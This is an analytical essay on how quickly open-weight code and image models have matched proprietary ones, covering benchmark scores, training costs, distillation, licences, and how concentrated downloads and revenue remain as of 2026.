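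StarCoder scored 33.6% on HumanEval, about the same as the 33.5% scored by code-cushman-001, the OpenAI model that first powered Copilot. StarCoder did better on DS-1000, a more realistic test of 1,000 data-science tasks using popular Python libraries. It solved 26.0% of them, compared with 18.1% for code-cushman-001.

DS-1000 also shows how much a claim of parity can depend on the test. CodeGen scored 87% as high as the Copilot model on HumanEval's small programming puzzles but only 65% as high on DS-1000, so HumanEval overstated how close CodeGen was to a working assistant.

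HumanEval scores had another weakness by 2023. The problems had been public for two years, so solutions to them were turning up in the code developers collected for training. BigCode searched its data for the answers to HumanEval and several other tests and removed 558 Python files.

| Model | Released | Trained by | Weights | HumanEval pass@1 | OpenAI model it matched | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
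| PolyCoder | February 2022 | Carnegie Mellon University | 2.7 billion | 5.6% | None | – |
| CodeGen | March 2022 | Salesforce | 16.1 billion | 29.3% | Codex of 2021 | 8 months |
| StarCoder | May 2023 | BigCode, with Hugging Face's chips | 15.5 billion | 33.6% | Copilot's first model | 23 months after Copilot's preview |

StarCoder is the closest thing to the "free copilot" that Pei had imagined. The project published the weights, the data and the code, although the model's licence forbids certain harmful uses. Software Heritage, one of the non-profits Pei had hoped might train such a model, supplied its archive of source code for the next version but did not pay for the training. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) credits an agreement between ServiceNow, Hugging Face and the chip maker Nvidia with making the training possible.

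StarCoder gave programmers a free model that matched the first Copilot, but only in May 2023, almost two years after Copilot's 2021 release. By then another OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, scored 45.9% on the same test.

### Building on released weights

Open code models improved quickly after that, largely because developers stopped training them from scratch. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) describes the strongest open code models of the time, including Code Llama, which Meta made by fine-tuning its general model Llama 2 on code. The best version scored 67.8% on HumanEval. Meta found that, for a fixed training budget, starting from Llama 2 worked better than training the same architecture on code alone. In 2021, OpenAI had compared code models with and without general pretraining and found no such advantage in final performance.

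DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Coder on 2 trillion tokens, most of them code. By the usual estimate, training its largest version, with 33 billion parameters, took about four times as much computation as training StarCoder. That version scored 50.3% after pretraining and 69.2% after DeepSeek fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Another developer started from the same pretrained weights, without having to pay for the pretraining, and produced a model that scored 79.9%.

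### Coding agents in 2026

By 2025, writing single functions had become too easy a test to distinguish the best models, and developers were turning to agents. A coding agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It reads and edits files, runs commands and checks the results until it marks the job as done.

Tests of code models changed accordingly. SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report from one of 12 Python projects, along with the project's code. The agent succeeds if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. Terminal-Bench gives agents longer tasks to complete at the command line.

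On these tests, the best open-weight models are now close to the proprietary leaders and sometimes ahead. The strongest come from Chinese companies. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and announced an improved version, K3.1 Pro, in October.

| Task | Open model | Proprietary model | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building web pages and interfaces (Frontend Code Arena) | K3 first, at 1679 Elo | All ranked below K3 at its debut | LMArena, from developers' blind votes |
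| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | K3: 88.3 | Sol: 88.8 | Mostly developers |
| Software-engineering tickets (FrontierSWE) | K3: 81.2 | Fable 5: 86.6 | Mostly developers |
| Harder command-line work (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | K3.1 Pro: 65.7% | Opus 5.5: 66.4%; GPT-6 Astra: 58.2% | Moonshot |

The first three rows come from Mozilla's September report and the last from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Open models lead on web interfaces, where people judge the result by looking at it. They are level with proprietary models on command-line work, since gaps of less than a point mean little. They trail on the software-engineering tickets, which are the closest of the four to a professional programmer's daily work.

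Developers choose which of their own results to publish, so their figures deserve some suspicion, but an outside check supported the claim for K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 itself and gave the model 67%, the highest score it had recorded at that point, according to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is slightly better than Moonshot's own figure. The model's strong performance also extends to some extent beyond code. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53. No open-weight model had come so close to the top before.

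When those figures appeared, only Moonshot had the weights. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model was still "open-weight" only in intention. Moonshot had promised the files by 4 November, and they are now on Hugging Face under a licence the company wrote. The listing, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights, about 180 times that of StarCoder.

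K3.1 Pro trails by design at writing working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). Maier reports that Moonshot measured this skill before the release and reduced it. A company that serves a model from its own computers can later restrict dangerous requests or cut off a customer. It can do neither once it has released the weights, so it has a reason to weaken the model first. If other developers do the same, open models may stay behind in some kinds of programming, however well they do in others.

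Other open developers also have models close to the best proprietary ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. They ran most of their tests themselves and averaged the results of four, two of them in coding. By that measure, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after 6 months. These delays are much shorter than StarCoder's, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

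DeepSeek's V4 family has trouble finding facts in very long texts. In a test reported by Mozilla, models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens. DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41% of them, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89%. An agent working on a large program has to keep track of code across thousands of files, so this gap could matter more in practice than a point or two on Terminal-Bench. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists DeepSeek's newer V4.1-Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro among the models that K3.1 Pro overtook on the general index.

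Scores also don't measure everything programmers want. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own average, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They say that Anthropic has built better products around its model, and that developers can raise their scores on public tests by training on tasks that closely imitate them. The product advantage has little to do with the weights, so an open model could catch up if someone built equally good tools for it. But training on imitations of the tests may mean that the models themselves are further apart than the table implies.

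### A coding agent for $2,000

Small teams have mostly stopped competing on pretraining and now look for cheap ways to turn an existing model into a good agent. The clearest example is *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), from Ai2, the non-profit behind Olmo. Ai2 fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model into a coding agent for $2,000, including the cost of making the training data. The project used 32 chips and had a core team of three.

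The method is a form of distillation, and its main trick is to avoid running any tests on the training examples:

1. The researchers pick a random function from a real program and tell a stronger model, the teacher, that it has a certain kind of problem. The hint is vague and may not even be true.
2. The teacher explores the program and makes a change.
3. The teacher then writes a description of that change, in the style of a request from one programmer to another.
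4. Starting afresh with only the description, the teacher tries to make the same change again.
5. A program compares the two attempts line by line. If the first changed ten lines and the second reproduced six of them, the overlap is 0.6. The researchers can keep only the attempts above some threshold, such as 0.5.
6. The smaller model trains on the records of what the teacher read, ran and edited.

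Earlier methods planted bugs in a program and checked each fix with the program's own tests, which required setting up a working copy of every project. Shen and colleagues found that their loose comparison produced equally useful training data. They estimate that it matches the performance of SWE-smith, one of those earlier methods, at 1/57 of the cost, and that of SkyRL, a reinforcement-learning project, at 1/26 of the cost.

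Shen and colleagues' coding agent solved 49.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people have checked for fairness, and 54.2% when it could process more text at once. At the time, these were the best results for any agent with open data, methods and code. The team could match Devstral-Small-2, a strong open-weight model with a similar purpose, for $9,000. They acknowledge that proprietary agents are more powerful.

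A small agent can do better when it specializes in one software project. After training on about 8,000 examples from a single project, at a cost of $1,300, the agent matched or beat its teacher model on that project. A company could do this with its private code and keep the resulting model private. This is an advantage of open weights, because owners of proprietary models rarely allow such extensive changes, and it doesn't require matching the leading model on every task.

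However, the $2,000 covers only the last step, which took 40 GPU-days, or 960 GPU-hours. Pretraining a model of the same size on 1 trillion tokens, as BigCode did with StarCoder, would take about 133,000 GPU-hours by the usual rule and cost around $270,000. Recent models train on many times more text. The teacher was another large model that someone else had paid for, and the team could run its weights on their own chips. Shen and colleagues also note that a student can seldom do much better than its teacher in general, so the method may stop working at the frontier, where no stronger teacher exists.

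### Who has managed it

Developers outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have matched proprietary code models several times, and first did so within a year of Codex. This is strong evidence that no single company could keep this capability to itself. BigCode also gathered enough permissively licensed code to train a model that equaled the first Copilot, without special access to GitHub, which answers one worry on Pei's mailing list, that outsiders would lack the data.

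The word "anyone" in step 1 is harder to defend. The developers that matched a leading model from scratch were Salesforce, the companies behind BigCode, and well-funded Chinese firms. The one university team that tried it alone got a fifth of the way. A non-profit could have raised StarCoder's $640,000 with a good campaign, but that money paid for a model that matched a two-year-old one. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which competes with current models, uses about 104 billion of its weights for each token, so each token of training takes almost seven times as much computation as it did for StarCoder. Moonshot also had to build K3 first.

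Ai2 showed that universities and non-profits can still do a great deal with weights that a richer organisation has released. How capable their models can become depends on how recent those weights are, and code models are quickly surpassed. StarCoder was the best open code model in 2023, and a year later several others had doubled its score. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek stopped releasing their weights, small teams could keep fine-tuning the models of 2026, but proprietary models would move ahead.

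## How closely open image models have matched proprietary ones

Open image models caught up with proprietary ones sooner than open code models did, but have since fallen further behind. By December 2022, anyone could download a model about as good as OpenAI's DALL-E 2. As of late 2026, the best open models are roughly a year behind the best proprietary ones, although a hobbyist can now afford to train a basic image model.

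### Why compression made training cheaper

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, meaning that it learns to predict the noise that a program has added to a captioned picture. The program picks a new noise level at random for each example, and training reduces this error:

error = sum, over every number in the picture, of (noise added − noise predicted)²

If the program added 0.5 to one number and the model predicted 0.3, that number contributes 0.04. The model also receives the caption, which a separate model called a text encoder has turned into numbers, so it learns which pictures go with which words. Developers commonly leave out the caption for about 10% of examples so that the finished model can predict the noise with or without a prompt. Exaggerating the difference between these two predictions makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

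The first strong diffusion models worked on raw pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues report in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) that training one often took between 150 and 1,000 days of a data-centre chip's time, and that much of that work went into details too fine for people to notice. Their method first trains an autoencoder to shrink a picture to a small grid of numbers and expand it again with very little visible loss. It then trains the diffusion model only on the small grids.

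A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. An autoencoder that shrinks each side eightfold and keeps four numbers per position reduces these to 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384, 48 times fewer. Using one chip and the same computing budget, Rombach and colleagues got much better pictures by training on compressed images than on pixels, although shrinking each side 32-fold lost too much detail. They also pointed out that an autoencoder needs training only once. Other developers can reuse it for free, and many have.

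### From DALL-E to Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced DALL-E in January 2021 and the much better DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and kept both models private. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (Ghosh and Fossas, 2022) quotes OpenAI's description of DALL-E as a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 trained on pairs of text and images. OpenAI did release the weights of CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits a picture, but not the 400 million captioned pictures it was trained on.

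LAION, a German non-profit that relies heavily on volunteers, used CLIP to build a public replacement for those pictures. Its programs searched an archive of web pages and collected links to images, along with the short descriptions that web designers attach for people who can't see them. CLIP scored how well each description matched its image, and LAION discarded the pairs that matched poorly. LAION released LAION-400M in 2021 and the much larger LAION-5B in 2022.

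LAION-5B contains a web address and a description for each image, along with extra information such as CLIP's score and an estimate of whether the image has a watermark. It does not contain the images themselves, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download them from the original sites, which include Pinterest, Etsy, DeviantArt and stock-photo agencies. The dataset also doesn't record whether the people who made the images agreed to their use. Links stop working over time, and in December 2023 LAION withdrew the whole collection after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION published a cleaned version the next year, but anyone trying to repeat Stable Diffusion's training exactly could no longer gather the same images.

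The OpenCLIP project then used LAION's image-text pairs to train versions of CLIP from scratch. Its first model came within half a percentage point of OpenAI's model of the same size on a standard test of image recognition. A publicly funded supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, supplied the computing power. The replication was open in a strong sense, since outsiders had the code, the weights and the list of data.

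Rombach and colleagues trained a text-to-image model with 1.45 billion weights on LAION-400M. Stable Diffusion then applied the same design to a larger LAION collection. Academics designed the model, the non-profit LAION gathered the data, and the start-up Stability AI paid for the computing. OpenAI contributed indirectly, because the first versions of Stable Diffusion used its CLIP model to encode prompts. Version 2 replaced CLIP with OpenCLIP in November 2022.

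Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* still lists these early models. It ranks models by blind votes, in which people choose between two pictures made from the same prompt without knowing which model made which. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from December 2022, scores 548 Elo points and DALL-E 2 scores 542, a tie within the margin of error. An open model therefore matched DALL-E 2 eight months after OpenAI announced it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from October 2022, scores only 455, which means voters would prefer DALL-E 2 about 62% of the time. The 4.2-gigabyte file that O'Brien defended belonged to this weaker first generation.

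### Training an image model for $1,890

The replication argument is meant to answer the worry that rising costs are concentrating the development of image models among those with large computers. Sehwag, Kong and colleagues (2024) began with that worry in *Stretching Each Dollar*. The team, mostly from Sony AI, trained MicroDiT, a model with 1.16 billion weights, for $1,890.

Sehwag and colleagues' model divides a compressed picture into patches, 256 of them for a small picture, and training takes more computation as the number of patches rises. Training on a random quarter of the patches takes much less computation, but it leaves out most of the picture and makes the results much worse. They therefore put a small network in front of the main one to process all the patches and mix some information from the whole picture into each, before the program discards three-quarters of them. Most of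 the training used pictures 256 pixels wide, followed by a shorter stage at 512 pixels, and each stage ended with a little training on all the patches. Training took 2.6 days on a machine with eight chips.

The $1,890 covers only that run. The team used an autoencoder from Stable Diffusion XL and a text encoder from Apple, both of which had cost other people far more to train. The figure also excludes the cost of running all the pictures and captions through those two models beforehand. For one of the datasets, the team used captions that another model had written.

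Sehwag and colleagues compare MicroDiT with earlier models on two measures. The older is FID, the Fréchet inception distance. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and FID compares the features of many generated pictures with those of many real ones. For a single feature, the calculation is

FID = (difference in averages)² + (difference in spreads)²

If a feature averages 10 with a spread of 2 in real pictures, and 11 with a spread of 1 in generated ones, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. The full calculation covers all the features together, and a lower score is better. The second measure, GenEval, tests whether a picture contains the objects specified in the prompt, in the right numbers, colours and positions, and a higher score is better.

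| Model | Training images | Computing, in A100 GPU-hours | Approximate cost | FID | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 650 million | 1,000,000 | $1.5 million | 10.39 | 0.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.8 billion, probably counting repeats | 150,000 | $225,000 | 11.18 | 0.43 |
| PixArt-α (2023) | 25 million | 18,000 | $28,400 | 7.32 | 0.48 |
| MicroDiT (2024) | 37 million | 1,270 | $1,890 | 12.66 | 0.46 |

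The cost estimates for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion use the same rental price as Sehwag and colleagues, $1.50 an hour per chip. O'Brien's figure of $600,000 for Stable Diffusion is consistent with the same number of hours at $4 each. The cost given for PixArt-α excludes the training of two existing models that its developers used, Google's T5 to process prompts and someone else's image model as a starting point. They also used 10 million private images, so outsiders could not have reproduced the model.

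Alibaba's developers too borrowed a text encoder and an autoencoder for Z-Image, a 2025 model with 6 billion weights. They reported that its full training took 314,000 GPU-hours and cost about $630,000, almost exactly what O'Brien quoted for Stable Diffusion three years earlier. On the blind-vote leaderboard, the fast version, Z-Image Turbo, scores 941 to Stable Diffusion 1.5's 455, which means voters would prefer it about 94% of the time. O'Brien was right that the same money would buy a better model, but it still wasn't enough to match the leader, OpenAI's best image model that December, which scores 1105.

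### What a good FID score is worth

A model that cost $28,400 to train beats DALL-E 2 on FID, and one that cost $1,890 comes close. This is weak evidence that either is comparable to DALL-E 2, because FID compares large groups of pictures and doesn't measure whether each picture matches its prompt. A model that drew cats when asked for dogs, and dogs when asked for cats, could still score well if the overall mix looked right.

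Sehwag and colleagues found this problem in their own results. They trained one model on 22 million real pictures and another on the same pictures plus 15 million generated ones. The two had the same GenEval score and nearly identical FID scores, 12.72 and 12.66, but the first model's pictures often didn't match the prompt. When the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare pictures made from a standard set of prompts, it picked the second model's 63% of the time and the first's 21%. GPT-4o is only a stand-in for human judges, but a good measure of quality should have detected a difference that large.

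MicroDiT also does poorly on the harder parts of GenEval. It puts objects in the right position 9% of the time, compared with 43% for DALL-E 3, which was almost a year old by then. It can't reliably write simple words in a picture. In 2024, a few thousand dollars was enough to train a model roughly as good as the first Stable Diffusion, given free use of other people's components. Anyone with that budget can therefore train something like the models artists first complained about, but it would not compete with the ones their clients use today.

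The extra 15 million pictures are also an example of distillation. They came from two public collections: JourneyDB, which contains pictures people made with Midjourney, and DiffusionDB, which contains pictures people made with Stable Diffusion. Midjourney is proprietary, so some of MicroDiT's improvement came from a model whose weights Sehwag and colleagues had never seen. They did not test the two collections separately, so the amount that came from Midjourney is unknown. Other researchers have copied from proprietary models more directly. In 2025, one group published ShareGPT-4o-Image, which contains about 91,000 examples generated with GPT-4o, and fine-tuned an open model from DeepSeek on it.

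### How the lag grew

The blind votes allow a better comparison over time because Artificial Analysis scores old and new models on one scale. The table below lists several models that led when they came out and the first open-weight model to reach each one's score, using scores from the September 2026 leaderboard.

| Proprietary model | Released | Elo | First open-weight model to match it | Released | Elo | Lag |
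|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | 542 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | December 2022 | 548 | 8 months |
| DALL-E 3 | September 2023 | 776 | Playground v2.5 | February 2024 | 776 | 5 months |
| Midjourney v6 | December 2023 | 874 | Infinity 8B | February 2025 | 874 | 14 months |
| GPT Image 1 | April 2025 | 1010 | Ideogram 4.0 | June 2026 | 1011 | 14 months |
| Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | 1100 | None by September 2026 | – | – | Over 10 months |

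The scores have margins of error of about nine points either way, so the exact lags in months are uncertain, and an open model can lag by many months yet be only slightly worse. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 [dev] came out in August 2024, eight months after Midjourney v6, and scores 33 points lower, which means voters would choose Midjourney's picture only about 55% of the time. Even so, no open model has matched a new leader within six months since early 2024.

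The gap in scores also grew. In November 2025, the best open model, FLUX.2 [dev], was 100 points behind Google's Nano Banana Pro. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 widened the gap to 171 points in April 2026. By September, the best open model was Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, with 1035 points, while OpenAI's newest, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, had 1195. With a 160-point gap, voters would prefer OpenAI's picture about 72% of the time.

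*Ant Group Open-Sources Ming-Image-0.2-Design* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this newer 6-billion-parameter model for posters, product pictures and web layouts ranked first among open models in November and 24th overall, about 169 points behind the best proprietary model. Faisal also writes that open models had trailed by a far wider margin a year earlier, but the September leaderboard puts the gap in November 2025 at only 100 points.

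Small changes in the gap mean little because the scores depend on who votes and which models they see. GPT Image 2 led Nvidia's open Cosmos3-Super by 109 points in an earlier 2026 edition and by 178 in September. The rise from 160 to 169 could easily be noise, but the longer lags are harder to explain as noise because they come from a single edition.

### Editing, text and professional work

A second leaderboard gives a similar result. Arena (2026) listed Qwen-Image-2.1 as the best open model for artistic pictures on 29 November, with "86% of the frontier score". This percentage makes the model look closer to the leader than it is, because an Elo scale has no natural zero. It trails the leader by about 200 points, so voters would prefer the leader roughly three times out of four.

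Open models come closer on editing, where a person supplies a picture and asks for a change. Arena's editing leaderboard of 16 November puts Qwen-Image-2.1 about 150 points behind, and Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* puts it 107 points behind. The gap was 165 points in January, according to LMArena's *Image Edit Arena* (2026), and 94 in Arena's February figures, after a model from the Chinese company Tencent appeared. It widened again after proprietary developers released better models. An open model can also come first on individual tasks. In a comparison Willison shared in October 2025, the open Qwen-Image-Edit was the only model to complete one of the edits.

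Open and proprietary models are harder to compare on rendering legible text, which matters a great deal for posters, packaging and advertising. Proprietary models are improving quickly at it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported a gain of 91 points over the previous version in Arena's text category, compared with 79 overall. Ming-Image-0.2-Design's developers say their model also renders text better than its predecessor, but that is their own assessment, and the model's overall rank does not measure text separately.

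These rankings may matter less to professionals than the scores suggest. Rebules (2026), in *Best AI Image Models 2026*, describes a test in which thirteen production professionals judged leading models for Everypixel, which sells AI image tools. They found that the differences among the top models were small and depended on the task. GPT Image 2 did best on precise commercial work but was slow, and they recommended the open FLUX.2 [klein] for trying out ideas quickly. This is some evidence that open models can be good enough for part of a job, and it suggests that studios use them alongside proprietary models more than in place of them.

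### Why the gap is wider than in code

The best open code models of 2026 took an average of five or six months to pass a leading proprietary model, as Cloutier and colleagues calculated it. Image models have recently taken more than twice as long. The difference between code and images is smaller when both are measured by blind votes, because open code models have also fallen behind. Kimi K3 was first in Arena's ranking for building web pages in July, but by 2 August it was second, 29 points behind, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). By 29 November, Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro was 139 points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2, IT之家 reported. Arena's categories have different voters and tasks, so a gap of 139 points in one is only roughly comparable to a gap of 200 in another, but open image models trail further than open code models on both measures.

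One likely reason for the gap is that the companies that release open image models keep their best ones private, whereas Moonshot published the weights of its strongest code model. Alibaba released the open Qwen-Image-2.1 in September, two months after its proprietary Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, which scores 53 points higher. HiDream, another Chinese developer, led the open models this spring, and within about two weeks its commercial version took second place overall, as 快科技's *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二* (2026) reported. Black Forest Labs offers FLUX.2 [pro] only as a service. These companies could narrow the gap by publishing weights they already have, so they are closer to the leaders in training skill than the open rankings suggest. This supports step 1 of the replication argument, at least for well-funded companies, but it doesn't help people who depend on what those companies choose to release.

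Licences further restrict some of the open models. The weights of Qwen-Image-2.1 are free for research, but gen-ai.news (2026) reports that commercial users need a separate licence. FLUX.2 [dev] is also limited to non-commercial use, according to the University of Virginia's *Image generation guide*, and only the smallest FLUX.2 model, with 4 billion weights, has a fully permissive licence. An illustrator who wants to sell pictures can't freely use either of these better-known models. Ming-Image-0.2-Design's licence does allow commercial use, but its developers tested the model on a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

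Open image models have one clear advantage over open code models because ordinary people can run them. Qwen-Image-2.1 has 7 billion weights, 400 times fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Martindale (2026) reports in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* that it makes a picture in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers. Artists can therefore run one of the best open image models at home, while programmers still have to rent the best open code model from someone with a data centre. Small models are also cheap to fine-tune, including on the work of a single artist who never agreed to it.

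## Whether open models reduce concentration

Other developers have matched proprietary code and image models often enough to show that a company rarely keeps a capability to itself for long. Step 2 of the replication argument is the larger claim that neither the capability nor the gains from it stay with a few companies.

### Four layers and an index

Concentration is the degree to which a few actors hold something. In AI, that can be any of four things:

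- capability, meaning models of a given strength and the ability to train them
- use, meaning whose models people run
- income, meaning who earns money from them
- inputs, meaning chips, data, capital, staff and access to customers

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. Three firms with 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market give 50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly gives 100² = 10,000, and a market with many tiny firms comes close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, which is about 2.6 in the three-firm example.

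Suppose one company trains an open model and ten others host it, each serving a tenth of the users. The index for hosting is 10 × 10² = 1,000, but the index for training is still 10,000. If the ten hosts rent their chips in equal amounts from two cloud companies, the index for chips is 5,000. How concentrated income is depends on the licence. If the developer charges nothing, the hosts share the revenue, but if it takes most of their revenue as a fee, income is nearly as concentrated as training. Releasing the weights has ended the monopoly on hosting this model, but one company still decides whether to train a better one.

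### How far behind open models are

The index needs market shares, which capability doesn't have, so researchers instead measure how far open models lag behind proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first matched or exceeded an open model's score on a general index to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level.

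By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by one day each day and shrinks when a stronger open model comes out, so it is lower on release day than on average. This measure also covers only scores that open models have already reached. Open developers may take more or less than 93 days to match the 368 scored by Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

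Other estimates of the lag are mostly longer. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to 8 points on its capability index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for two skills, cybersecurity and reasoning about photos of half-built furniture. The British government's AISI and the US government's CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026.

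| What the test covers | Source | Date | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability | Epoch AI | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability | CAISI | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |

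Task length accounts for some of the differences. On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months old. On longer exercises that a model has to complete by itself, it was closer to Opus 4.5, which was seven months old.

The measured gap also depends on whether a test's questions are public. Across 17 tests in 2026, the best open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Training on public questions, or on imitations of them, probably inflates the public scores. Scores on private tests may be too low, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and some hosts serve a slightly worse version of a model than its developer would.

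It is unclear whether open models' lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In cybersecurity, however, AISI found that the lag had shrunk from between six and ten months for open models released in 2025.

A lag of a few months can still mean a noticeable difference in what a model can do. METR, a research organisation, measures the longest tasks, in hours of human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Using METR's data, Mozilla found that open models lag proprietary ones by 4.4 months. The task length that proprietary models can handle has been doubling every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can. If a proprietary model can handle a twelve-hour task, an open one can handle a task of about seven hours.

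All these estimates count from the date a proprietary model becomes publicly available. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had been using Fable 5.1 internally for two months before its release, the 93-day lag would become about five months. The lag between the best model any company holds and the best one people can download may therefore be longer than the table shows. Open developers also finish their models some time before releasing them, so the difference in training skill may be smaller than this longer lag implies.

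Capability therefore spreads fairly quickly, and it reaches small users too, at a lower level. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year. However, a few companies always have the newest capability, and only a few others are close behind.

### Whose models people download

The most detailed record of how people use open models comes from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025, counting one download per user per day. Most of its comparisons over time exclude models more than a year old, because automatic software keeps downloading some old models that hardly anyone uses.

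Before late 2022, three American companies, Google, Meta and OpenAI, accounted for 40% to 60% of model downloads. The concentration index was roughly 3,000 to 6,000 in 2021, depending on whether it was calculated by developer or by country. Stable Diffusion then attracted thousands of hobbyists, who made fine-tuned versions and add-ons for particular artistic styles. Developers outside the top twenty increased their share of downloads from 20% to over 50%, even when Longpre and colleagues credited each adapted model to the developer of the original. Concentration started to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together accounted for 14% of recent downloads, and China's share (17.1%) passed that of the United States (15.8%).

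By this measure, open models are still very dispersed. In the year to August 2025, the shares of the ten leading developers contributed about 460 points to the index, and all the others together could add at most about 100. A market of around twenty equal firms would have a similar total.

The most downloaded developer, with 16.4% of downloads, was lmstudio-community, which repackages other people's models to run more efficiently. Three groups of this kind had over 22% of recent downloads. Counting them as separate developers makes the ability to train a model look more widespread than it is. Most downloads are also of small models. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, and models that generate text accounted for only a fifth of downloads. Longpre and colleagues treat downloads as at best a proxy for use. Still, the download figures show that many people adapt and share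 open models, which hardly anyone outside a proprietary company can do with its models.

### Requests and revenue

Downloads earn nothing directly, so the best public evidence on income comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between hundreds of models. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that proprietary models handled 80% of the tokens there, at about six times the average price of open models. At that ratio, proprietary models would take 96% of revenue (80 × 6 = 480, against 20 for open models), which is close to what the researchers observed between May and September 2025. MIT Sloan reported average prices per million tokens of $1.86 for proprietary models and 23 cents for open ones, a ratio of about eight, which would give proprietary models 97% of revenue at the same share of tokens.

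Open models now handle most of the tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace, up from about a third in late 2025, according to NeuronFeed. In August 2026 DeepSeek passed Google in weekly requests there, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Mozilla reported that eight of the marketplace's ten busiest models that month had open weights.

Current revenue shares are harder to establish. Mozilla announced in July 2026 that open models had a third of usage and 4% of revenue, but these figures seem to come from different periods. Business Standard (2026) dates the 4% to mid-2025, when open models had a fifth of usage. If proprietary models still cost six times as much per token, open models with half of all tokens would earn about 14% of revenue. That would be more than three times their 2025 share, but most of the revenue would still go to proprietary model owners.

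Revenue is also concentrated in a few products. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked OpenRouter weekly from February 2024 to October 2026. In the median week, ten model versions took 88% of the revenue. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone took more than 80%, a share that adds at least 6,400 points to the index.

A leading version on OpenRouter loses half of its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. About four-fifths of that loss goes to newer versions from other firms. Revenue is therefore concentrated at any given moment, but not in the same version for long. This turnover reflects some competition, though it may be mostly among a handful of companies with the money to keep releasing stronger models.

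Zhang and colleagues' demand estimates help explain why a short lag can cost so much income. In their data, a model that is one standard deviation more capable (a typical gap between models on sale) gets about 15 times the share of tokens, while halving a model's price multiplies its share by only about 1.6. They warn that they may be underestimating the effect of price, because expensive models can have advantages that the data don't capture. Even so, a somewhat less capable open model would have to be far cheaper to compete for the same customers.

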